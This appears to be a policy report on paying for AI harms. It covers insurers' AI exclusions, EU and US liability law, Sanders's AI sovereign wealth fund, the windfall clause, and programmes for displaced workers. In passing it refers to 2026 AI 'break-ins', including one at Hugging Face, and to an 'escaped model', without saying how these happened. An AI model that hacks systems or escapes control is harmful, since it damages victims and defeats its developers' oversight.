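Insurers are moving to cover less AI risk, while some lawmakers want more cover. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard business policies. WR Berkley's wording would exclude any "actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans yet to apply its exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for most American commercial insurers, released optional clauses that exclude generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury as well as for harms such as defamation, while another leaves bodily injury covered.

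The exclusions affect ordinary claims as well as catastrophic ones. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary contained a false claim that Wolf River was being sued. If a small business's chatbot made a similar mistake, its insurance policy might no longer cover the claim.

Insurance for AI harm is still available, however, and some insurers are developing policies specifically for AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen by then. That was before the break-ins of 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* describes insurers as still deciding how much AI risk to accept. Making insurance compulsory now might therefore effectively ban any developer that no insurer would cover. Safety advocates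 might welcome that, but insurers would be deciding which developers could operate.

### European law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and according to its introductory text, courts should treat AI providers as manufacturers. A victim must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Companies cannot exclude this liability through their terms of service.

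The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to property or data that isn't used only for work. It does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear any losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not help those customers, though contract law might.

For frontier AI, the most important gap is a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer could argue that this defence applies if its model had dangerous tendencies that no available test detected. Countries have some freedom to remove the defence. Finland will continue to reject it and Germany will mostly keep it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

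Many countries are late in writing the directive into national law. In late summer Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland still had not published a draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence rules. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 in an effort to simplify EU law. The European Parliament debated the subject again in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members want a new liability law, and that one of them wants it to cover testing and development as well. According to the same article, the centre-right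 considers the EU's existing AI Act sufficient. The Commission has not proposed a replacement.

Italy has acted alone, and since 30 September 2026 people harmed by AI there have been able to demand evidence, rely on a presumption of causation and sue the company's insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed extending strict product liability to software and AI, but according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), its final report is not expected until late 2027.

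### American law

The United States has no federal liability law for AI, so courts apply older state rules. The most developed bill is the Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would let people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also sue over an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if the developer had been careful. Unlike the European directive, the bill counts financial loss as harm.

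The bill fits a dangerous chatbot better than an escaped model, because its strict-liability rule concerns defects "at the time of sale or distribution", and a company doesn't sell a model that it is still testing. It is also unclear whether Hugging Face could sue under the bill. One section covers liability for harm to businesses, but the section on lawsuits mentions only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general.

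The AI LEAD Act does not require insurance. If a developer is bankrupt, the bill makes the deployer, the business that uses the model, pay instead. A hospital could therefore owe damages for a fault in software it had only licensed. This would give hospitals a reason to choose well-funded developers and ask for proof of insurance. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still lists the bill as introduced, and it will lapse in early January along with the other pending bills.

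Other federal proposals are at an earlier stage. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March 2026 would create similar rights to sue and override some state AI laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that, after the break-ins became public, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability at a hearing on 30 September. A week later, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers.

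Supporters of developer liability now include David Sacks, a White House adviser, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Anthropic of wanting a "liability shield" from the government and called the idea "bad business for the American people", according to The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026). But an executive order from December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of light regulation, according to Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk*.

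States are still proposing AI liability laws. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would hold the developer liable when an AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended the act or was careless. A New Jersey bill would apply strict product liability to chatbots, including those shops use for customer service. It was still in committee on 10 November, according to The Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026).

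Courts may settle some of these questions first. In late September 2026, a California nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. That same week, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. Such an order would work more like a conditional pause than a price on harm. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

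### Who receives the money

Liability is no substitute for taxes and benefits, because it compensates only people who can prove that someone wronged them, which leaves out most of those who lose from AI. A translator who loses work to cheaper software would get nothing, because no court treats lawful competition as a legal injury. Even the AI LEAD Act, with its broad definition of harm, would not help, because software that translates well has no defect. A law making the seller pay for the translator's loss would set a principle that also required every new bakery to compensate existing ones for lost customers. Courts would also have to decide which of several AI companies had displaced which worker, even though such a law could work in theory, since the client would still gain enough to buy the software at a higher price.

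Among those who can sue, richer victims tend to receive more. American courts base much of the compensation for a death on lost earnings. For someone with 30 working years left, lost earnings come to roughly $1.2 million at a salary of $40,000 and $12 million at $400,000. Developers thus have less financial reason to protect poorer people. If AI drove down wages, companies would also owe less for the same fatal accident.

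Under Weil's proposal for punitive damages, the victim of a $100 million accident might receive another $47.5 billion for a catastrophe that never happened. Some American states already take a share of punitive awards. A law could send most of this money to a public fund for safety research, or for victims of companies that are bankrupt and can't pay them, without weakening the developer's incentive to prevent accidents.

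### Who bears the cost

Developers would pass on part of their damages and premiums to customers. If a developer with $20 billion in sales faced $600 million in these costs and passed them on in full, its prices would rise by 3%, as much as under Casar's token tax. Unlike that tax, the increase could depend on how dangerous each product is. A developer or insurer that understood the risks would charge more for an agent that can attack computer networks than for a translation tool, giving customers a reason to choose the safer product.

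Without compulsory insurance, strict liability favours companies with little to lose. A start-up with $50 million can ignore nearly all of a $10 billion risk that a large rival has to take seriously. Compulsory insurance reverses the advantage. At the nuclear industry's rate of 0.22%, $10 billion of cover costs $22 million a year, which is 44% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 million and less than 0.05% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Linking the required cover to dangerous capabilities, as Weil suggests, would spare start-ups with weaker models, though not a small company at the frontier. Licences can also put new competitors at a disadvantage.

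Strict liability could also make large developers larger. Kahn warns that it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. If a developer has to pay when a law firm misuses its model, it may prefer to sell legal services itself and control how the model behaves. The developer might prevent more accidents that way, but it would also collect profits that now go to the law firm.

Developers of open models are in the hardest position because they lose control of a model once people download it, and many charge nothing, so they have no revenue to pay for insurance. The European directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product may still be liable for it. This protects volunteers while leaving someone to sue when a commercial product fails. It does much less about misuse,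 because a criminal who downloads an open model to attack a power grid is unlikely to have insurance or assets.

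## Public ownership of AI companies

Taxes and damages take money from AI companies but leave their owners in charge. If the public owned part of the companies, it would share in their profits and might have a vote on how they develop AI. Supporters hope that sharing the profits would spread AI's gains and that voting would make AI safer.

A government can acquire shares in AI companies by buying them or by requiring companies to hand them over as a tax. Companies can also keep their shares but promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares ways of sharing AI's wealth by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives people money but very little control over the companies that earn it. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets for the public, gives them slightly more control,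 but officials still act on their behalf.

### Sanders's stock tax

Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026, companies would owe a single tax, paid in shares, if they took in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) objects that this is a massive group. Because coverage depends on revenue, a maker of warehouse robots could owe the tax even though its robots are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, while a laboratory that had built a dangerous model but sold almost nothing would owe nothing.

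Each company would issue new shares to the government until the government held half. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so someone who owned 10% of it would then own 5%. The government would receive half of every class of share, which matters because founders often hold shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 80 ordinary shares with one vote each and 20 founders' shares with ten votes each. The founders start with 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%. The tax would double the total to 560 votes, leaving the founders with 36%.

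A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, and the government would take half of the AI business only. A company that underpaid would owe 60% of its shares instead of 50%. A company that moved its legal headquarters abroad would usually still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or its old shareholders kept a majority.

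Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and put as many representatives as they could on each company's board.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

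### The $1,000 payment

The fund would pay out 5% of its average value each year, minus running costs. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that this would give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. With 340 million people, the sum works out:

$$\frac{0.05 \times \$7\ \text{trillion}}{340\ \text{million}} = \$1{,}029.$$

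The title of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) is wrong, because paying everyone $1,000 a month would require a fund of about $82 trillion.

The estimate dates from June and depends on share prices. A fall of only 3% would take the payment below $1,000.

| Fall in AI share prices | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.0 trillion | $1,029 |
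| 10% | $6.3 trillion | $926 |
| 25% | $5.25 trillion | $772 |
| 50% | $3.5 trillion | $515 |

*Ray Dalio warnt nach den Billionen-Börsengängen*, a German article on the year's largest share sales, reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell to $81.91 within a week. Half of Anthropic would have supported a yearly payment of $129 per American at the first closing price and $109 at the second. SpaceX, which also develops AI, was trading 7% below its June issue price. The bill would smooth such swings in the fund's value by averaging its month-end values.

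Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would not lose any money spent on the shares, but people who relied on the payments would receive less. The yearly payment from Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

A valuable fund may also have little cash. The investor Ray Dalio points out in the German article that people cannot spend wealth until they sell it, and the bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private owners hold the other half. That is about as much as the largest technology companies will spend on data centres in 2026. The commissioners could sell shares, but selling 5% of the fund's holdings every year would cut its stake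 from 50% to 30% in a decade and reduce its votes. Congress would also have to approve the spending.

Most people would still gain from the transfer. A $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,600 per American, while existing shareholders would lose half their stake. Someone with $10,000 of AI shares in a pension would lose $5,000 and gain a claim worth $20,600. Only people with more than about $41,000 in these companies would lose overall, assuming the tax did not reduce the companies' value.

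### Smaller stakes and bought shares

Sanders's bill draws on a framework developed by two law professors, according to their article *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026). Their original proposal, *Sharing the Algorithm*, was more modest and did not envision a controlling stake. It would set a rate that gives the public some voice and compensates workers and creators without driving away much private investment, and it leaves the exact figure to politicians. Bearer-Friend and Polcz chose shares over cash partly because a tax paid in shares reaches companies with no taxable profits and foreign investors whom the United States otherwise struggles to tax. The fund would keep its shares to retain its votes, and could borrow against them when it needed cash. Borrowing would add a risk, since the debt would remain if share prices fell.

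In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in the broader economy as well as in AI companies. Prospect reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since proposed giving 5% of the company to a national fund and suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same.

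The hedge fund Bridgewater called in August for immediate policy action on AI, citing social disruption and catastrophic accidents. *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026) describes the firm's plan for a 35% tax on AI use, which Bridgewater thinks could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. The government would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give the shares directly to citizens, so that politicians would have less control over the benefits.

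The table compares the plans, assuming that the companies are worth $14 trillion, as Sanders's estimate implies, and that each stake pays 5% a year. It treats Bridgewater's $600 billion as a total and applies Altman's 5% to every company that Sanders would tax.

| Plan | Public stake | Yearly payment per person | Who votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | 50% | $1,029 | Seven commissioners |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | Less than control | Depends on the rate | Board of a public fund |
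| Altman's offer | 5% | $103 | Not settled |
| Bridgewater | About 4% | $88 | Individual citizens |

Bridgewater's plan would slow AI mainly through the tax. If demand responds as in the earlier example of token prices, a 35% tax would cut AI use by about 35%. The share purchases would have the opposite effect, because they would raise AI share prices, which would benefit existing owners and make it easier for the companies to raise money. Citizens' votes would add little to safety because, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz observe, most small shareholders are passive. Bridgewater would rely instead on closer supervision of any company that controls more than roughly 5% of American or global AI computing capacity, and on regulators who regularly interview laboratory staff about safety.

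### A promise to give away extreme profits

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a contract that needs no legislation. An AI company would promise, before it had any serious prospect of enormous profits, to donate part of any such profits to benefit humanity. The promised share would rise as the company's profits grew relative to world output.

| Part of yearly profits, as a share of world output | Share donated |
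|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of the profits between $0.268 trillion and $2.68 trillion, and 20% of the rest:

$$0.01 \times 2.412 + 0.20 \times 2.32 = \$0.488\ \text{trillion},$$

or about a tenth of its profits. Signing costs far less than that, because the company probably never earns so much and would pay only decades later. If the chance is 1%, O'Keefe and colleagues value the promise at about $650 million.

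The clause would redistribute very little of any profits below that scale. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company with profits of $1 trillion would owe $8.8 billion, about a dollar for each person on Earth. The clause's advantage over a national tax is that the money could go to people in any country. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a tax might be better overall and that companies could evade the clause through loopholes or break it. The clause would be hardest to enforce when it matters most, because a company earning a tenth of the world's income might be more powerful than the court that ordered it to pay.

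### What public votes could block

Sanders's office says that the commissioners would use their votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people". Under American company law, shareholders elect directors and vote on major changes such as mergers, but they don't normally vote on whether to release a product, so the commissioners would have to work through the board.

If the fund chose five of a board's ten directors, those five could block any release that came before the board, because a tied vote fails. But managers usually decide on releases themselves. The bill doesn't require companies to get board approval for them, and the five directors would need a sixth vote to impose that requirement. The fund might win more than half of the seats, because some private shareholders never vote. If the owners of a tenth of the private shares didn't vote, the fund would cast 50 of every 95 votes.

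Public directors could do some things that regulators find difficult. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that owners have direct access to information and can act before harm occurs. A director might learn that a company was using a risky model internally long before any outsider did. When testers could not say whether OpenAI's Astra was safe, five public directors could have refused to release it, if managers had put the release to a vote. The bill would also protect these directors from lawsuits for putting safety ahead of profit.

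Much would depend on the commissioners. According to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the commission would include a member with expertise in AI safety, but the bill's text requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. A former AI executive could qualify two years after leaving the industry. The commissioners would have five goals: public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so commissioners who wanted faster AI development could justify it as good for the fund's finances.

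The bill also forbids what could be the fund's most valuable use, which is getting AI companies to slow down together. A company that slows down alone loses business to its rivals. The fund would own half of every company, so it would gain little when one beats another, and its commissioners could tell all of them to slow down. But the bill bars the commissioners from using their votes in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. This rule guards against price-fixing, but a court could easily apply it to a joint pause. Congress could fix this by exempting safety decisions.

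### Whether shared gains would calm the race

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that spreading AI's profits across borders could reduce hostile competition between countries. A country has less reason to take risks to win if it expects a share of the gains no matter who wins.

For companies, the effect depends on whether the public shares the costs of competing as well as the prize. Suppose spending another $10 billion would raise a company's chance of winning a $120 billion prize by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is $12 billion, so the company spends the money. If the public owns half of the company, the private owners expect to gain $6 billion and pay $5 billion, so they still want the company to spend it. A promise to give away $30 billion of the prize would cut the expected gain to $9 billion and leave the company paying the full $10 billion, so it would not spend the money.

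A windfall clause can therefore weaken the race, while a stock tax without active commissioners does not. But under the clause O'Keefe and colleagues propose, a company keeps at least 99% of its profits if they are below 1% of world output, so donations in that range would have to be much larger. Companies that did not sign would still keep all their profits. And a company that stood to earn less might cut spending on safety tests first.

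Money is only one reason to race to develop AI. Some founders trust themselves with a dangerous technology more than they trust their rivals, and governments fear military defeat. A promise of future payments would not reassure a government that expected the winner to become too strong for anyone to enforce the promise.

### A regulator that profits from the industry

Prospect warns that a government that owned hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would have a strong incentive to make sure the companies succeeded. The federal government already has some of this incentive because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. If it also owned half the shares, it would be entitled to 60.5% of profits before tax.

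Suppose a safety rule would cost the companies $100 billion in profits and prevent $150 billion of expected harm. A government that counted all of the harm would adopt the rule whether or not it owned the shares. But the government loses revenue immediately, while the harm might come after the next election. If politicians count only 30% of the harm, or $45 billion, they will still adopt the rule if the government owns no shares and loses $21 billion, but they will reject it if the government owns the shares and loses $60.5 billion.

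American states came to depend on tobacco companies in this way without owning them. Under a 1998 settlement, American cigarette companies make yearly payments to the states. In 2003 an Illinois judge required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment. Dozens of state attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, then supported a smaller bond. In China the conflict of interest is structural, because the body that regulates tobacco also runs the state company that sells nearly all of the country's cigarettes.

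Norway's experience with oil is more mixed. In 1991 it imposed a carbon tax on offshore oil production while the state owned all of Statoil, the largest producer, which shows that a government can tax pollution by a company it owns. But Norway has kept opening new areas to drilling. The Commons' *What Is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* cites an argument in *The Guardian* that the Norwegian wealth fund's stakes in oil companies made it harder for the government to push those companies towards greener policies. It is hard to tell how much the state's interest in oil revenue explains Norway's choices, since its politicians also need the votes of oil workers.

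Sanders's bill has several safeguards. Commissioners could not own AI shares and could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. They would have to publish their votes every quarter and could not use the fund to rescue a failing company. However, the commission would sit inside the Treasury, which would also collect the tax and determine the value of shares that have no market price.

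Diversifying the fund would weaken the conflict further. If AI companies made up a fifth of a fund paying $1,029 a year, a 10% fall in their shares would cost each person $21, compared with $103 if the fund held only AI shares. This favours OpenAI's design, but a diversified fund of the same size would have fewer votes in AI companies and so less power over safety. Giving shares directly to citizens, as Bridgewater suggests, would keep the profits out of the government's budget, but voters would have a reason of their own to oppose rules that lowered share prices.

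Equal government stakes across the industry are safer than stakes in selected companies. The Trump administration has made 30 investments in strategic companies since January 2025, including Intel and U.S. Steel, for a total of $27 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider the risk of corruption far greater when a government invests in particular companies. A government that owned part of only one AI developer could also profit by regulating that developer's rivals more harshly.

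### Expropriation and investment

Trump said in June that making the public partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called Sanders's proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

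Shareholders would almost certainly sue over Sanders's tax. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair value when it takes private property, and if courts treated the tax as a taking, the public would have to pay about $7 trillion for the shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that courts are more likely to find a taking when a charge falls on a particular property or pays for a particular purpose than when it raises money for the general welfare. Both sides would have an argument, because the tax would fall on one industry but Congress could spend the money on almost anything that raises living standards.

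Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the tax to handicap American companies and drive AI work abroad. In theory, an unforeseen one-time tax can't discourage investments already made, but investors might fear a second one. If they saw a 1 in 5 chance of losing half their shares again, they would pay about 10% less for the shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think AI is lucrative enough to withstand the tax, though they admit any forecast is speculative. Bridgewater, despite its own plan for a heavy tax, warned clients in July that regulation could disrupt AI spending by lowering returns or making them less certain, according to CNA's *Government engagement with AI creates more uncertainty for investors*.

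Sanders's tax would not really be a one-time tax for a company that kept issuing shares. Each time it issued a share to an investor or employee, it would have to give the fund another. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, half of it owned by the fund, and sells $20 billion of new shares to build a data centre worth $W$ billion. The fund still owns half of everything and the new investors need shares worth $20 billion, so the original private owners are left with

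$$\frac{200 + W}{2} - 20 = 80 + \frac{W}{2}.$$

The existing shareholders had $100 billion before, so they gain only if the data centre, which cost $20 billion, is worth more than $40 billion. If the company paid for it with past profits or a loan, it would need to be worth only a little more than $20 billion. The tax would therefore slow young companies that depend on outside investors much more than established ones with large profits, however careful each was about safety.

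The $200 million threshold also gives start-ups a reason to limit their sales. A single sale that took a start-up worth $10 billion over the threshold could cost its owners $5 billion. The start-up could avoid the tax by staying below the threshold and relying on investors' money while it trained more powerful models.

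## Help for displaced workers

A public fund like the one Sanders proposes would pay everyone the same amount, including people who had lost nothing. Programmes for displaced workers direct the money to those whose jobs disappear. The Hamilton Project (2023) estimates that Americans who lose a job they have held for many years typically earn 15% to 25% less for the rest of their working lives, a total loss of about $220,000.

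### Measured effects on employment

Economists have found little sign so far that AI has put large numbers of people out of work. American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). That rate makes the labour market look slightly stronger than it was, because employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and 178,000 people left the workforce. But Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest since 1969.

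A survey of employers and workers in 14 countries, published in the OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, found no widespread displacement. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of the firms using AI had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff, while 12% of the firms not using AI had cut staff. Only 9% of the AI users that made cuts said AI played a major role, which is about 1% of all the firms using AI.

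The main warning concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records of millions of American workers. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no such gap. The gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. The economists do not claim that AI caused all of the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and part of it began before generative AI.

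Other studies have mixed results. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. In Germany, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed jobs has fallen by 14% since 2022, but an EU agency found no disproportionate effect on young people across the bloc, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Canadian employers have cut youth hiring more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in jobs AI could take over, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

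People who lose exposed jobs seem to struggle to find new work. Goldman Sachs found that they took about a month longer than other displaced workers to do so, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

### Employers' explanations and economists' forecasts

Employers' own explanations suggest a larger effect. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 692,510 announced American job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of them, or 21% (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*, 2026). The cuts blamed on AI still equal less than 0.1% of American jobs.

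Monthly job cuts attributed to AI fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. AI's ability to do people's work did not change that much, so the count must depend heavily on a few large announcements and on which explanation employers prefer at the time. Some technology firms are cutting staff to free up money for AI, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026), whether or not AI can do the work. The count can also understate AI's effect, because it leaves out jobs that companies never advertise.

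Workers report less displacement than the headlines suggest. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 Americans, about 3% of whom said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. But the survey covered only employed people, so it missed anyone who had lost a job and not found another.

Forecasts are much gloomier than current data. Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers, and has put the American total at about 15 million over a decade, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). Briggs found that companies have tended to automate during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, then dropped in each downturn and did not recover. If AI follows that pattern, the calm of 2026 is a poor guide to the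 next recession, when displaced workers would be looking for jobs while few employers were hiring.

### Retraining

The longest American effort to help a particular group of displaced workers is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to imports. Workers petitioned the Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether imports had caused their job losses. Those who qualified could get training and extended unemployment benefits. Congress let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in 2022.

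Evaluations of TAA disagree. In *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) matched participants with similar people who claimed ordinary unemployment benefits, and found that participants earned about $3,300 less than this group in the fourth year after losing their jobs. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites this study and three earlier ones as reasons to abolish the programme. But people who sign up for two years of training may have worse prospects to begin with, in ways that matching cannot detect.

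Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoids this problem. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, and cases were assigned to them in a way that was close to random. Workers with a lenient investigator were therefore more likely to get help, but otherwise resembled those with a strict one. Over ten years, the approved workers earned about $50,000 more, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. This is better evidence than the matched comparison, and it suggests that retraining can raise earnings for a while.

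*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four randomized trials of courses designed with employers in growing industries, and found that the courses raised earnings by roughly an eighth to a third. The courses screened their applicants, most of whom were poor, so the results may not apply to other displaced workers, such as a 50-year-old accountant.

AI adds the risk that a new skill will not stay valuable. Suppose a course costs $10,000, the trainee gives up $40,000 of pay to attend, and the new job pays $10,000 a year more than the trainee would otherwise earn. The $50,000 investment takes five years to recover. If AI takes over the new job after three, $20,000 of it is lost. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which industries people should retrain for.

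### Wage insurance

TAA also offered wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who accept a worse-paid job. It paid workers aged 50 or over up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, according to the NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*. Someone who went from $45,000 a year to $35,000 could receive $5,000 a year, or $10,000 in all. Unlike unemployment benefits, which stop when a person finds work, wage insurance starts then, so it rewards people for returning to work sooner.

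The age limit provides a natural experiment, since people just over and just under 50 are otherwise very similar. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance*, compared the two groups. Those eligible for wage insurance were more likely to have a job during the first two years and earned more in total over the long run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. AI Frontiers puts the gain in employment at 8% to 17%. The government gained money overall because it paid less in other benefits and collected more tax.

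Earlier evidence was less encouraging. In the 1990s, a randomized trial in Canada offered to cover 75% of displaced workers' lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within six months. The offer raised full-time employment at six months by only about 4 percentage points. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects in Virginia.

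These studies followed relatively few workers in labour markets that still had jobs for them. If millions of people received top-ups at once, some would take jobs that others would have filled, and employers could offer lower wages because the government was covering part of the difference. The payments were also small. A total of $10,000 would replace less than 5% of the $220,000 a long-serving worker typically loses.

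Neither part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) would have helped the young people in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They could not show that they had lost a job, because nobody had hired them.

### Short-time work and longer benefits

Under short-time work, a company reduces everyone's hours instead of laying people off, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. If orders fall by 20%, a company with 100 employees can keep them all by moving them to a four-day week. AI Frontiers credits Germany's version, *Kurzarbeit*, with helping the country avoid rising unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis.

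The best estimates come from Italy, where a firm's eligibility during the same crisis depended on its size and industry. *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2023) found that access to the scheme cut hours per worker by about 40% and raised the number of people employed by a similar proportion. The benefit ended with the subsidy, and workers were no more likely to have a job later. Temporary support is enough if orders recover. But if AI has permanently taken over a fifth of a firm's work, the government must either pay workers for the lost day each week indefinitely or let the layoffs happen. Short-time work would still be useful in a recession, when firms might otherwise dismiss people before finding out whether AI could replace them.

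Longer unemployment benefits give people more time to find a suitable job, but may also lead them to search less hard. In *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance over the Business Cycle*, Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2012) compared Germans just above and below the ages at which benefits became longer. Each extra month of benefits lengthened time out of work by about a tenth of a month, whether the economy was strong or weak. At that rate, the 26 extra weeks in Senator Wyden's bill would keep people out of work for less than three weeks longer on average. The study covered 20 years and several recessions, so it is a better guide to a broad shock than most of the other studies.

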